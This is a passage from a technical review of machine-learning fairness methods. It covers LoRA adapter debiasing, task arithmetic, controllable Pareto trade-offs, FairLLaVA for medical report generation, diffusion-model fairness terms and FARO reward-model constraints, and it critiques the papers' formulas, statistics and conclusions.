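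**Adversarial training.** The parties take turns. In the officer's turn, an output layer learns to predict gender from W + S + T, while S learns to make that prediction fail. In the developer's turn, S stays fixed and T learns the task:

output layer: minimise gender loss of (W + S + T)

S: maximise gender loss of (W + S + T)

T: minimise task loss of (W + S + T)

Nothing in the developer's turn discourages T from putting the gender information back.

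**Orthogonality.** The officer trains S to predict gender, as before, but the finished model doesn't contain it. S only tells the developer which directions to avoid:

minimise task loss of (W + T) + λ(‖A_T A_Sᵀ‖² + ‖B_Tᵀ B_S‖²)

A and B are the two thin matrices of each adapter. The penalty is zero when the adapters read from and write to directions at right angles to each other.

The formula printed in the paper instead subtracts the identity matrix from each product. Another term in the objective pushes each adapter's product with itself towards the identity matrix. As printed, the two terms are smallest when the task adapter is identical to the gender adapter, which is the opposite of the stated aim. This is probably a misprint, but if the code contains the same formula, the experiments didn't test orthogonality.

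### Which strategy won

Kamalaruban and colleagues used a vision model with 86 million parameters and adapters of rank 4. They tested it on about 20,000 faces from UTKFace and 202,599 from CelebA, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The table covers six of their nine tasks. Each cell lists accuracy, the gap between men and women in true-positive rates, and the gap in positive predictions (demographic parity), in that order. All values are in percentage points and averaged over three seeds.

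| Task | Ordinary LoRA | Subtraction | Adversarial | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40 (UTKFace) | 89.7 / 7.0 / 20.4 | 89.1 / 8.6 / 20.9 | 87.2 / 5.7 / 18.1 | 89.9 / 7.6 / 20.7 |
| Bald | 98.3 / 43.3 / 8.6 | 98.3 / 42.9 / 8.4 | 95.0 / 2.5 / 12.8 | 98.6 / 1.7 / 8.5 |
| Smiling | 93.0 / 4.2 / 14.6 | 92.9 / 4.8 / 14.4 | 90.1 / 3.2 / 11.6 | 93.2 / 4.2 / 14.5 |
| Young | 86.6 / 14.5 / 30.3 | 86.7 / 15.1 / 31.1 | 73.5 / 26.9 / 36.1 | 87.0 / 14.5 / 30.5 |
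| Attractive | 82.9 / 26.4 / 46.9 | 82.6 / 25.8 / 46.9 | 74.0 / 26.5 / 40.2 | 83.1 / 24.8 / 46.5 |
| Blond hair | 93.7 / 16.7 / 27.4 | 93.8 / 21.6 / 26.8 | 91.4 / 15.7 / 22.4 | 93.9 / 15.8 / 27.2 |

Kamalaruban and colleagues conclude that the orthogonality loss consistently reduces bias while maintaining or improving performance. The only large reduction was on the baldness task, where the gap in true-positive rates fell from 43 points to 2. But the reported rates imply that only about three of the roughly 30,000 test images showed a bald woman. Ordinary LoRA correctly classified about half of them and the orthogonality version all of them, so the reduction comes from one or two images. On the other eight tasks the gap changed by at most 1.6 points, and the parity gap changed by at most 0.4 points on any task.

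The orthogonality version was at least as accurate as ordinary LoRA on every task, with gains of up to 0.4 points. These gains could come from the extra penalty preventing overfitting, regardless of what S has learned. Repeating the training with a random adapter in place of S would have tested this.

The effect may also be small because the frozen model's internal vectors already contain information about gender, and the output layer can use it no matter how T is arranged. *FairNVT* (2026) describes a method that works on the vectors instead of the weights. It trains a task adapter and a sensitive adapter together, penalising similarity between the vectors they produce and statistical dependence between the task vectors and the sensitive labels. It also applies a fairness loss to the predictions. This is more direct, but it requires both task and sensitive labels for the same images.

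Adversarial training lowered the parity gap on five of the nine tasks, but accuracy fell on all nine, by 0.7 to 13 points. Subtracting S had little effect, probably because it reverses the gender signal without removing it, and a newly trained output layer can use the reversed signal just as easily.

A 2026 version of the study, *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Representation Fine-Tuning*, adds entropy maximisation. In its usual form, this method trains the model to leave a gender classifier undecided:

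minimise task loss − λH, with H = −Σ p(g | x) log p(g | x)

Here p(g | x) is the probability the classifier assigns to gender g for image x. The entropy H is highest, at 0.69, when both genders get 50%, and falls to 0.33 when they get 90% and 10%. Maximising H rewards the model for making the classifier uncertain, whereas adversarial training rewards it for making the classifier wrong. A classifier that is confidently wrong about everyone still reveals gender, because anyone can reverse its predictions.

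According to the 2026 version, entropy maximisation and the orthogonality method both beat ordinary LoRA in overall performance and fairness. Adversarial training was less consistent, and subtraction was ineffective. However, the fairness methods did worse on some measures, such as the ratio between groups' false-positive rates. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025) provides some independent support for the approach. There, a variant called focal entropy gave more accurate and fairer classifiers than an older entropy method on datasets that included CelebA.

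### Whether exchanging adapters protects privacy

The officer sends the gender adapter to the developer once with subtraction and orthogonality, while adversarial training requires them to exchange adapters in every round. In each case, the officer keeps the gender labels and the gender classifier's output layer, so the developer receives neither.

The method doesn't stop the developer from predicting gender. The officer trained S to make gender easy to read from the model's internal vectors, so a developer could add S to the model, label a few dozen faces by hand and train a new output layer. An adapter may also reveal which people were in its training data, through membership inference. Kamalaruban and colleagues didn't test either attack and leave differential privacy to future work, so no experiment supports their claim that the method doesn't compromise consumer privacy.

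Splitting the labels between two parties also makes the outcome hard to check. Computing a gap in true-positive rates requires the task label, the gender label and the prediction for each person. The researchers had all three, but in the situation they describe neither party would have them all, so the developer couldn't tell which value of λ worked best.

### Adding updates trained on separate groups

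Subtracting an adapter is one case of task arithmetic, which treats the change in a model's weights during fine-tuning as something to add, subtract or scale. Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues (2025), in *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic*, studied what this does to gaps between groups. They divided the training data by group, fine-tuned a full copy of the model on each part, and added the resulting updates to the original weights θ₀:

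θ = θ₀ + c × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … )

Δ₁ is the change produced by training on the first group's data, and c is a scale the developer chooses after training. The main experiment used Llama 2 7B to detect hate speech in short comments, with seven gender groups and eight racial groups.

On the gender data, accuracy peaked at a scale of about 0.2, where the gaps in demographic parity and equalized odds were relatively large. Above 0.3, accuracy stayed close to that of full fine-tuning and LoRA while both gaps shrank. Adding the updates at the scales with the best training accuracy (0.8 for gender and 0.5 for race) was fairer than full fine-tuning for five of the seven gender groups but only three of the eight racial groups.

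A second experiment added one group's update to a model already fine-tuned on everyone's data, changing weights that every group shares. Adding the update for men or for Asian people reduced the average gaps, while adding the one for Native Americans increased them and left accuracy about the same. Training on more data about a badly served group, or adding the equivalent update, therefore doesn't reliably help.

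Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the parity gap:

gap ≤ 2K × Σ |c_g − 1| × ‖Δ_g‖

K limits how fast the model's scores can change with its weights, and c_g is the scale for group g. The proof assumes that the scales add up to the number of groups, so a scale shared by all groups can only be 1. The bound therefore can't explain what happened in the experiment as the shared scale varied from 0 to 1. It does fall to zero as every scale approaches 1, which seems to match the experiment, but the proof assumes that the gap is zero at that point.

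Scaling the existing updates by a new value of c takes no further training. But producing the updates takes seven rounds of full fine-tuning, one for each gender group, and every example needs a group label.

### Choosing a point on the trade-off

Scaling lets a developer choose between accuracy and fairness after training. Multiple-gradient descent manages the conflict during training, by looking for a step that improves both. Let a be the gradient of the main loss and f that of the fairness term. At each step the method finds the weighted average of the two with the smallest length:

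minimise ‖αa + (1 − α)f‖, with α between 0 and 1

For two losses the solution is α = (f − a)·f / ‖a − f‖², cut off at 0 or 1.

Suppose the main loss has gradient a = (10, 0) and the fairness loss has gradient f = (−1, 1), so that the main loss is much steeper and the two partly conflict. Their sum is (9, 1), whose dot product with f is −8, so a small step against it makes fairness worse. Multiple-gradient descent keeps the main loss from dominating by giving it a small weight, α ≈ 0.10, which makes the combined gradient about (0.08, 0.90). The dot product of this gradient with both a and f is about 0.82, so a small step against it lowers both losses at the same rate.

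Training stops making progress when no step improves both losses. These points make up the Pareto front, where improving either fairness or accuracy worsens the other. Plain multiple-gradient descent does not let the developer choose where on the front training ends, and in practice different starting points led to nearly the same result.

The Controllable Pareto Trade-off method (CPT) of Du and colleagues adds that control. The developer specifies a target ratio between the fairness loss and the main loss. A ratio of 2:1 allows the fairness loss to be twice the main loss and so favours accuracy, while 1:3 favours fairness. If the actual ratio is far from the target, CPT trains only on whichever loss is too high. Once the ratio is close, CPT applies multiple-gradient descent to three losses: the main loss, the fairness loss and the KL divergence between the actual and target proportions.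 It also ignores the gradients of parameters with small values, which Du and colleagues regard as mostly noise.

The CPT experiments used a small sentence encoder, not LoRA. The table gives results for detecting toxic comments, with fairness measured across four racial groups. The fairness gap sums how far each group's true-positive and false-positive rates are from the overall rates. The comparison method minimises a weighted sum of the two losses.

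| Target, fairness loss to main loss | CPT, accuracy | CPT, gap | Weighted sum, accuracy | Weighted sum, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 73.2% | 7.9 | 74.8% | 7.4 |
| 3:2 | 72.5% | 5.3 | 74.4% | 6.7 |
| 1:1 | 72.1% | 3.5 | 74.4% | 5.9 |
| 2:3 | 71.4% | 2.8 | 74.2% | 5.1 |
| 1:2 | 70.8% | 2.6 | 74.1% | 5.1 |
| 1:3 | 69.8% | 2.6 | 50.8% | 0.1 |

CPT's results change smoothly with the developer's preference. The weighted sum's results barely change until the last row, where the classifier is reduced to guessing, which is fair but has no predictive value. However, the weighted sum at 2:3 is both more accurate and fairer than CPT at 2:1 or 3:2, so CPT is worth using here only for gaps below about 5.

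The second task was to identify five medical occupations from biographies, with gender as the sensitive attribute. Plain multiple-gradient descent reached about 90.5% accuracy with a gap of 7.2, beating four of CPT's six results on both measures. CPT's fairest model had a gap of 4.3 but only 75.8% accuracy.

An average can also hide how a model became fairer. Du and colleagues looked at small samples of ten men and ten women per occupation. When they changed the target from 2:1 to 1:2, the gap between male and female surgeons closed because the model correctly identified fewer of both. Its rate fell from 50% to 10% for men and from 40% to 10% for women. For physicians, the gap narrowed because the men's rate rose from 80% to 90% while the women's stayed at 100%.

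### Why small batches hide the gap

All of these weightings depend on a gradient that training estimates from one batch at a time. A fairness term based on equalized odds compares only examples with the same true label, and a batch may contain few of these from each group.

Suppose a batch contains 14 positive examples from one group and 2 from another, and the model's true-positive rate is 0.5 for both. The real gap is zero. The standard deviation of the estimated gap is

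√(0.5 × 0.5/14 + 0.5 × 0.5/2) ≈ 0.38

With two examples, the second group's estimated rate can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. The estimated gap is as likely to favour one group as the other, so it averages zero over many batches, but its absolute value averages about 0.30. A fairness term that penalises the absolute gap would therefore measure an average gap of 30 percentage points in a model that has none.

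A real gap is also hard to detect in a single batch. If the true rates are 0.55 for the first group and 0.45 for the second, the second group has the higher rate in about a third of batches, and the fairness term then pushes in the wrong direction. Training usually compares average probabilities instead of counting decisions, which reduces the noise but doesn't remove it.

The toxicity experiment has numbers of this kind. Its training data had 5,636 toxic comments in the white subgroup and 183 in the Asian subgroup, out of about 19,000 comments. A random batch of 128 contains about 38 toxic comments from the white subgroup and one from the Asian subgroup, and 29% of batches contain no toxic comments from the Asian subgroup. FairLoRA has the same problem, because it computes its penalty within each batch. With 100 kinds of aircraft, many classes would have one image or none in a typical batch,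 so the penalty would largely measure differences between individual images.

CPT's running average of gradients is meant to smooth this out. The highest setting Du and colleagues report keeps 88% of the old average at each step, which cuts the standard deviation of a noisy quantity to about a quarter if batches are independent. In their toxicity experiment, the average mainly improved the developer's control over the gap. Changing the target from 1:1 to 1:3 was meant to increase fairness, but the gap rose from 1.7 to 3.6 without the average and fell from 3.5 to 2.6 with it.

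Averaging gradients across batches can't fully correct a term based on absolute gaps, because when a batch shows the wrong group ahead, its gradient points in the wrong direction. Averaging each group's rate over many batches before comparing the groups would avoid this, though the older rates would come from slightly outdated versions of the model. Sampling the groups more evenly also helps. In a batch of the same size, using eight positive examples from each group instead of 14 and 2 reduces the standard deviation of the measured gap from 0.38 to 0.25.

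## Fairness terms alongside a text-generation loss

Written text is harder to compare between groups than a classifier's labels. Two reports on the same X-ray can use different words and both be right. Few medical reports mention the patient's race, so there are rarely group words to swap. Researchers have instead applied fairness terms to a model's hidden states, the vectors it computes before producing each word, or to the probabilities of particular words.

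### How FairLLaVA works

In *FairLLaVA*, Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to write reports on medical images, aiming for equal accuracy across all patient groups. Earlier research had found that models can recognise a patient's race from an X-ray. Bhosale and colleagues suspected that report-writing models use such cues as a shortcut instead of signs of disease.

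An image encoder first turns the picture into vectors, and a small network called the projector translates these into a form that the language model can read. Training has two stages:

1. The projector learns from the ordinary next-token loss on the reports, while the image encoder and the language model stay frozen.
2. The projector continues to learn, together with a LoRA adapter on the language model and a small classifier that tries to predict the patient's race, age group and gender from the hidden states. The original weights of the language model and the image encoder stay frozen.

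The total loss in the second stage is

L = λ₁ L_class + λ₂ L_info + λ₃ L_text

L_text is the next-token loss. For each attribute, the other two terms are

L_class = −(1/B) Σᵢ log φ(aᵢ | hᵢ)

L_info = (1/B) Σᵢ log φ(aᵢ | hᵢ) − (1/(B(B − 1))) Σᵢ Σⱼ log φ(aᵢ | hⱼ), with j ≠ i

B is the number of images in the batch, aᵢ is the attribute of patient i, hᵢ is the hidden state for that patient's image, and φ is the probability the classifier assigns. L_class trains only the classifier, while L_info, the fairness term, trains only the adapter and the projector. L_info estimates the mutual information between hidden states and attributes by measuring how much better the classifier predicts a patient's attribute from that patient's hidden state than from another patient's.

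Suppose a batch contains one man and one woman, and the classifier assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct gender for each. L_info is then log 0.9 − log 0.1, or about 2.2. If the classifier can only guess, L_info is log 0.5 − log 0.5 = 0.

However, L_info can fall below zero, although true mutual information can't. If the classifier gives the correct gender a probability of only 10%, L_info is −2.2. Like adversarial training, the loss therefore rewards a model for making the classifier confidently wrong. FairLLaVA reduces this problem by updating the classifier at every step, so it can learn to reverse its predictions. When Bhosale and colleagues instead trained the classifier first and froze it, the reports were worse.

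Unlike a term based on counterfactual pairs, L_info applies to every training image, because every patient in the data has demographic labels. But it doesn't directly penalise unequal report quality. If older patients' X-rays are harder to read, a model that encodes no information about age will still describe them less accurately.

### Results on X-rays and skin lesions

The largest experiment used MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays with about 400,000 training images. The table gives two measures of report quality, each scored from 0 to 100. RadGraph-F1 compares the findings and their locations with those in the original report, and GREEN uses a language model to look for clinically significant errors. Each gap is the difference between the best-served and worst-served groups. LLaVA-Rad, an earlier model of the same general design, is the closest comparison to training without the fairness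 term.

| Method | Race gap, RadGraph / GREEN | Age gap, RadGraph / GREEN | Gender gap, RadGraph / GREEN | Overall quality, RadGraph / GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | 6.2 / 8.0 | 20.0 / 16.9 | 2.2 / 2.3 | 29.8 / 35.8 |
| Reweighting | 5.3 / 5.5 | 8.6 / 14.9 | 1.1 / 0.0 | 20.8 / 24.4 |
| Resampling | 7.7 / 15.3 | 7.5 / 16.1 | 0.6 / 1.2 | 25.6 / 34.6 |
| Adversarial classifier | 3.5 / 3.0 | 1.6 / 11.3 | 0.6 / 0.3 | 10.6 / 9.4 |
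| FairLLaVA | 3.5 / 10.0 | 5.6 / 12.3 | 0.5 / 1.8 | 28.5 / 34.3 |

Reweighting gives the rarer groups more weight in the loss, and resampling shows the model their images more often. The adversarial classifier had some of the smallest gaps, but only because its reports were poor for everyone. FairLLaVA cut the age gap on RadGraph from 20.0 to 5.6 points and lost little overall quality. But its race gap on GREEN grew from 8.0 to 10.0.

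Race, age and gender are correlated among these patients, so Bhosale and colleagues also compared groups while holding the other two attributes fixed. In this comparison, the race gap on GREEN fell from 6.3 to 4.8, and the age gap on RadGraph fell from 10.4 to 7.3. The age gap therefore shrinks in both comparisons, though by less in this one, while the direction of the change in the race gap depends on the comparison used.

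On PadChest, a Spanish collection with about 87,000 training images, the results hardly changed. The age gap on GREEN fell from 31.5 to 30.5 points and the gender gap from 4.8 to 4.6, while overall quality rose from 39.8 to 40.0. Bhosale and colleagues describe the PadChest gaps as substantially reduced, but these figures don't support that.

Their main measure combines quality and equality in one equity-scaled score:

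equity-scaled score = overall quality / (1 + gap)

FairLLaVA had the best score in 7 of 12 comparisons on MIMIC-CXR and 5 of 8 on PadChest. The score is meant to stop a uniformly bad model from looking fair, but its formula doesn't reliably do this. When GREEN is compared by gender, reweighting scores 23.4 and FairLLaVA 12.3, because reweighting has almost no gap between the sexes. Yet FairLLaVA's reports were better for both sexes, since even the sex with the worse reports must have an average GREEN of at least 32.5, compared with about 24 under reweighting.

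The score also depends on whether quality and gap are expressed as percentages or fractions. With percentages, a model with a quality of 30% and a gap of 5 points scores 30/6 = 5, and a model with a quality of 10% and a gap of 1 point also scores 10/2 = 5. With fractions, the first model scores 0.30/1.05 = 0.29 and the second scores 0.10/1.01 = 0.10.

This may explain why FairLLaVA scored about 69 for each attribute on a third quality measure, CheXpert-F1, while an earlier fairness method scored about 24. A score of 69 is possible only if the gap is below half a unit, so the gaps were probably fractions. In that case, the comparison mostly reflects overall quality.

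The third dataset, HAM10000, contains about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions. FairLLaVA raised the equity-scaled accuracy of diagnoses from 14.1 to 19.6 for gender and from 2.0 to 2.6 for age. Without the underlying gaps between groups, we can't tell whether the groups became more equal or the diagnoses became more accurate. The adapters on *FairLLaVA*'s Hugging Face page show that the skin model also used a different base model and image encoder from the X-ray models.

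Removing information about age or race could also remove something a doctor needs, since some diseases are more common in some groups. Bhosale and colleagues checked how often the generated reports mentioned common findings in each group, and most rates were within a few points of those in the real reports. But they included only findings present in at least 70% of a group, which excludes the rare findings a model is more likely to lose.

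### Robustness or a weak fairness term?

L_info has a separate weight for each attribute. On MIMIC-CXR these were 0.2 for race, 0.6 for age and 0.1 for gender, roughly in proportion to LLaVA-Rad's gaps. Bhosale and colleagues report that raising these weights changed the equity-scaled scores only marginally and that changing the weight of the text loss also made little difference, which they interpret as stability.

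In the earlier toy example, the gap depended on the ratio between the two weights. A real model could be insensitive to that ratio for two reasons. The fairness term may be so weak that the text loss determines the outcome at every weight tested. In the toy example with the steeper main loss, doubling λ from 0.1 to 0.2 only moves the gap from 0.99 to 0.98. Or the fairness term may already have reduced the classifier to guessing, in which case L_info has little left to correct and a larger weight adds nothing.

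The weights alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The printed formula sums the text loss over every token of every report but averages the fairness term over a batch. If the code follows the formula, a weight of 0.6 could give the fairness term very little influence. But training software usually averages the text loss, which would make the fairness term relatively much stronger.

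A better test would be to train a new classifier on the finished model's hidden states. The fairness term worked if this classifier predicts age and race no better than chance, and was too weak if it still predicts them easily. Bhosale and colleagues don't report such a test, or a run with all three fairness weights at zero. Their results are mixed. On MIMIC-CXR the age gap shrank and quality fell slightly, as one would expect if the fairness term had a real effect. On PadChest neither changed much, as one would expect if the text loss dominated.

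Their search for good weights also casts doubt on the claim of stability. The table gives equity-scaled RadGraph scores, where higher is better.

| Weights for race, age, gender | Race | Age | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 (main experiment) | 6.34 | 4.06 | 19.40 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 2.77 | 3.85 | 18.98 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 5.62 | 3.42 | 22.45 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 5.30 | 3.24 | 24.74 |

The first two rows differ only in the gender weight, yet the race score falls by more than half. If overall quality stayed the same, the race gap grew from 3.5 points to about 9.3.

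Chance is the most likely cause. An analysis of 2,000 test cases included only 51 Hispanic and 77 Asian patients, and the race gap depends only on the best- and worst-scoring groups. If individual report scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, a perfectly fair model would still show an average race gap of about six points. Bhosale and colleagues also warn that the equity-scaled score varies widely.

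The scores varied too erratically to show the effect of the weights, so the experiment does not demonstrate either robustness or a weak fairness term.

### Diffusion language models

The weight had a much clearer effect in *Beyond Model Weights* (October 2026), a study of diffusion language models. These models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, often several at a time, instead of writing from left to right. Saito, Oba and colleagues tuned three of them with LoRA on 10,000 questions from Open-BBQ, a version of BBQ in which the model explains its reasoning before choosing an answer.

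They used two main losses. One was ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers. The other was self-distillation, in which the model learns to predict early on, when most of the text is still blank, what the original model would predict once more of it is filled in. To each they added a fairness term:

L = main loss + λ × average of V(G)

G is a set of words for contrasting groups, such as "old" and "young", and V(G) measures how unequal their probabilities are at a blank position. V can be the log-ratio that Qian and colleagues used in 2019, the variance of the log-probabilities, or the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The last is a bounded measure, related to the KL divergence, that compares the words' shares of their combined probability with an equal split. If "he" has a probability of 4% and "she" 1%, the three values are about 1.39, 0.48 and 0.05. The same λ therefore gives each version a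 different influence on the loss, and Saito and colleagues used a weight of 30 for the divergence and 1 for the other two. They applied the term only to ambiguous questions.

The table gives results for LLaDA-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The last column follows from the accuracy and the bias score.

| Training | Ambiguous accuracy | Ambiguous bias score | Stereotyped share of wrong answers |
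|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 0.123 | 71% |
| Self-distillation | 82.1% | 0.064 | 68% |
| Self-distillation, divergence, λ = 10 | 91.5% | 0.035 | 71% |
| Self-distillation, divergence, λ = 30 | 97.9% | 0.011 | 76% |
| Self-distillation, variance, λ = 1 | 93.1% | 0.033 | 74% |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 96.5% | 0.015 | 71% |
| Fine-tuning on answers, divergence, λ = 10 | 98.6% | 0.007 | 75% |
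| Fine-tuning on answers, divergence, λ = 30 | 99.9% | 0.000 | – |

With self-distillation, a larger weight on the divergence clearly lowered the bias score, so the main loss was not strong enough to cancel the fairness term. With fine-tuning on answers, the main loss alone cut the score from 0.123 to 0.015, because it already teaches the model to say that it can't tell.

In shorter trial runs, a weight of 1 on the variance term worked better than weights from 0.03 to 0.3. At a weight of 3, the term overwhelmed the main loss, and the model's responses shrank to less than a third of their length and no longer included an answer in the required format.

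The last column shows that the models mostly learned to abstain. When they named someone without evidence, they chose the stereotyped person about as often as before. The rise to 76% is based on only about 100 answers, so it may be due to chance. The training and test questions probably share many of BBQ's templates, so the models may not abstain as readily on unfamiliar questions.

Fairness terms usually target the words that the model has to choose between. In the trial runs, self-distillation alone gave a bias score of 0.072, and applying the variance term to the two people in each question lowered it only to 0.062. Adding a list of 159 word sets lowered it to 0.024. The researchers built the sets automatically from word frequency and part of speech, so some are odd, such as one that groups "plumber" with "gay" and "queer".

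Saito and colleagues found that the longer list made the probabilities within each set more equal. It also reduced the sets' average total probability by more than half compared with self-distillation alone, so the model became less likely to mention any of the groups. This fits with the model abstaining more often.

### How sampling changes the measured bias

A developer can make a diffusion model faster by having it fill in more blanks per step, but the model then chooses each of those words without seeing the others, which can make the text less coherent. The developer also chooses how long a block of text the model works on at once, and whether it fills in the blanks it is most confident about first or in random order. Saito and colleagues tested 24 combinations of these settings.

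| Model and training | Lowest ambiguous bias score | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B, none | 0.095 | 0.153 |
| LLaDA-8B, fine-tuning on answers | 0.006 | 0.169 |
| LLaDA-8B, self-distillation | 0.049 | 0.118 |
| LLaDA-8B, self-distillation and divergence | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| LLaDA-1.5, fine-tuning on answers | 0.009 | 0.066 |
| LLaDA-1.5, fine-tuning on answers and divergence | 0.005 | 0.103 |

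The same fine-tuned LLaDA-8B could look almost unbiased or more biased than the original model, depending on the setting. Its bias score was 0.015 at the default setting and 0.169 at the highest, but the latter is unreliable because 41% of the answers at that setting were unreadable and excluded from the score. The next highest score, 0.086, was still far above the default.

The fairness term narrowed the range for LLaDA-8B after self-distillation but widened it for LLaDA-1.5 after fine-tuning on answers. Lowering the average bias therefore doesn't guarantee a low score at every speed, so a developer who plans to run the model faster needs to test it at that speed.

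One possible reason is that fine-tuning on answers covered only the last five tokens, all of them blank, whereas the finished model writes its reasoning first. Neither the main loss nor the fairness term trained the model on that reasoning, which can change with the sampling settings.

### When a penalty on forgetting blocks fairness

The KL penalty that developers use to preserve a model's general abilities can also preserve its biases.

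In *Diagnosing the Performance Trade-off in Moral Alignment*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained BERT and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on 10,000 news texts with the gendered words swapped, so fairness came from the data rather than from a separate term in the loss. They measured bias with StereoSet, where a score of 50 is ideal, and forgetting with perplexity. They then added a KL penalty with weights of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1.

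The penalty failed in both models, but in different ways. BERT still reached a StereoSet score close to 50, but it forgot about as much as it did without the penalty. In Llama, the penalty reduced forgetting but also prevented training from removing the model's stereotypes, and perplexity still rose from 19 to 40.

The Llama result shows that a loss meant to preserve the model can override fairness training, although that loss was the KL penalty, not the next-token loss. The evidence comes from only one small model, and Liu and colleagues trained for up to 400 passes through the data, far more than is usual for a language model. They don't mention adapters, so the result may not apply to LoRA. Applying the KL penalty only to texts without gendered words might reduce the conflict, but they didn't try this.

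The BERT result needs some caution as well, because its good StereoSet score may partly reflect damage to the model. A control experiment also brought the score to 50, even though its training texts contained no gendered words and so taught the model nothing about gender. In that control, BERT forgot much more than it did with the swapped texts, and its score then tended to overshoot into the opposite stereotype.

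Training on the original gendered texts caused about as much forgetting as training on the swapped ones. BERT's accuracy at classifying sentences as positive or negative was also similar after both. The forgetting came mainly from the long fine-tuning rather than from swapping the gendered words.

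## Fairness constraints on the reward model

A reward model gives each response a single number, so comparing groups is much easier than with written text. Any language model trained on those numbers may inherit their biases. Choi and colleagues therefore put the fairness constraint on the reward model and leave the later stages of preference training unchanged. They call the method Fairness Aware Reward Optimization (FARO) and claim several mathematical guarantees, including that a fairer reward model leads to a fairer language model. The proofs don't establish that last claim, and the experiments test the reward models without training a language model on them.

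### Ranking as classification

As before, y₁ is the response that a person preferred and y₂ the one they rejected. The reward model gives this choice a probability of

p = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

If p is above 50%, the reward model agrees with the person. FARO treats this agreement as a classifier's "positive prediction", which here does not mean a favourable outcome such as a loan. FARO keeps the usual loss and adds a limit on how far the average of p may differ between groups. The limit comes in three versions.

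Demographic parity compares the plain averages. If p averages 72% in one group and 64% in another, the gap is 8 percentage points.

Equalized odds normally compares people with the same true outcome. FARO's formula instead separates the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly from those it ranked wrongly. Suppose it ranks 90% of one group's pairs correctly and 60% of another's, and p averages 0.8 on correct pairs and 0.3 on wrong ones in both groups. The constraint compares these averages between groups, so the gap is zero, although the model is wrong four times as often about the second group. In an October 2025 draft, Choi and colleagues used the human label. But y₁ is by definition the response the person preferred, so that label never varies, and the constraint would be the same as demographic parity. The two constraints gave different results in the experiments, so the code probably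 computed something else.

The third version, called counterfactual fairness, requires parity within each level of an attribute that may legitimately matter. For example, a tutoring chatbot may take a student's age into account but not their gender, so FARO would compare girls and boys of the same age. The October draft also calls this conditional fairness, which is a better description because the constraint involves no causal model or counterfactual pairs.

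### Whose group?

The group label can describe a person in the prompt, such as the girl or the boy in BBQ's maths question, or the person using the chatbot. FARO's experiments used PRISM, whose labels describe the people who gave the feedback. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) introduced this collection of preferences from 1,500 people around the world.

With such labels, demographic parity means that the reward model predicts different people's choices equally well. This is a reasonable goal, but a model can meet it and still reward stereotypes. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and could systematically reward harmful stereotypes. Correcting the first fault needn't correct the second, and would make it worse if the people whose choices the model predicts badly tend to prefer prejudiced answers.

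### How the training works

Counting correct rankings gives no useful gradient, so FARO constrains the average of p, a smooth substitute. Equal averages don't guarantee equal decisions, as shown by the earlier example of two groups that each had an average approval probability of 55%.

Three genders and three employment statuses make nine combined groups, so comparing every pair would take 36 constraints. FARO picks one group as an anchor and compares only the other eight with it. This allows larger gaps between those eight. If each may differ from the anchor by 5 percentage points, two of them could differ by 10, with one at 75%, another at 65% and the anchor at 70%.

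Each comparison with the anchor becomes two limits, one for each direction:

q₁ − qᵢ ≤ γ and qᵢ − q₁ ≤ γ

Here q₁ is the anchor's average, qᵢ is another group's average, and γ is the largest gap the developer accepts. Using two separate limits works better with small batches than penalizing the absolute gap within each batch, which counts random differences as unfairness. With two limits and fixed weights, random differences in opposite directions cancel over many batches, as long as the code scales each example by its group's size in the whole dataset. This matters for FARO because its experiments used only 16 examples per update.

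Training then alternates between the model and the weights:

1. Set the weight λ of every limit to zero.
2. Train the reward model on the main loss plus each λ times the amount by which the gap exceeds its limit, until the total hardly changes.
3. Raise λ for every limit that the model breaks and lower it for the others, keeping each λ between zero and a cap R.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds, then average the parameters of the T reward models.

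The last step, averaging networks from different rounds, is questionable for neural networks. The procedure as printed starts every round from new random parameters, and the average of networks with different starting points is often much worse than any one of them. The October draft allows the developer to keep the network from the round that does best on validation data instead, which is safer.

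Choi and colleagues describe the procedure as the proxy-Lagrangian method of Cotter and colleagues, but the printed version updates λ using the smooth gap instead of the real count of decisions, so it lacks that method's main safeguard.

### The fairness certificate

The first guarantee, which Choi and colleagues call a fairness certificate, is that with probability 1 − δ the finished reward model satisfies

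gap ≤ ρ + O(R/√T) + O(√(log(1/δ)/n))

The first term, ρ, is the error from stopping step 2 early. The second term shrinks with more rounds, and the third shrinks as the size of the smallest group, n, grows.

The third term can be large. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up study, PRISM's participants included 969 white, 122 Black and 95 Asian people, and only 21 non-binary people. If the big-O constant is 1, the term at 95% confidence is 0.18 for a group of 95 and 0.38 for a group of 21. Participants who rated several sets of responses would lower these figures somewhat, but we learn less about a group from several choices by one person than from the same number of choices by different people.

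The proof has a more basic problem. It starts from a standard inequality that compares the weights chosen during training with any fixed set of weights. Choi and colleagues set the fixed weights to zero, which removes the term containing the violations, so the inequality no longer limits the violations. The next step also assumes that the group averages are convex functions of the model's parameters, which is not true of neural networks.

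Choi and colleagues' test on US census data, where a classifier predicts whether someone has a job, contradicts the claim that the certificate covers all three kinds of gap even though each run constrains only one. Training with demographic parity cut the parity gap from 3.7 to 0.7 points and raised accuracy from 87.7% to 88.9%. But the equalized odds gap was 11.1 points, almost the same as the ordinary classifier's 11.2. Training with equalized odds lowered that gap to 7.3, though the ordinary classifier's 11.2 has a reported spread of 13 points either way.

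### The limit on drift

The second guarantee concerns the language model that the developer trains on the reward. Let π₀ be the model before this training, π the model afterwards and Δ the largest gap between groups. Then

Δ(π) ≤ Δ(π₀) + √(2 × KL(π ‖ π₀))

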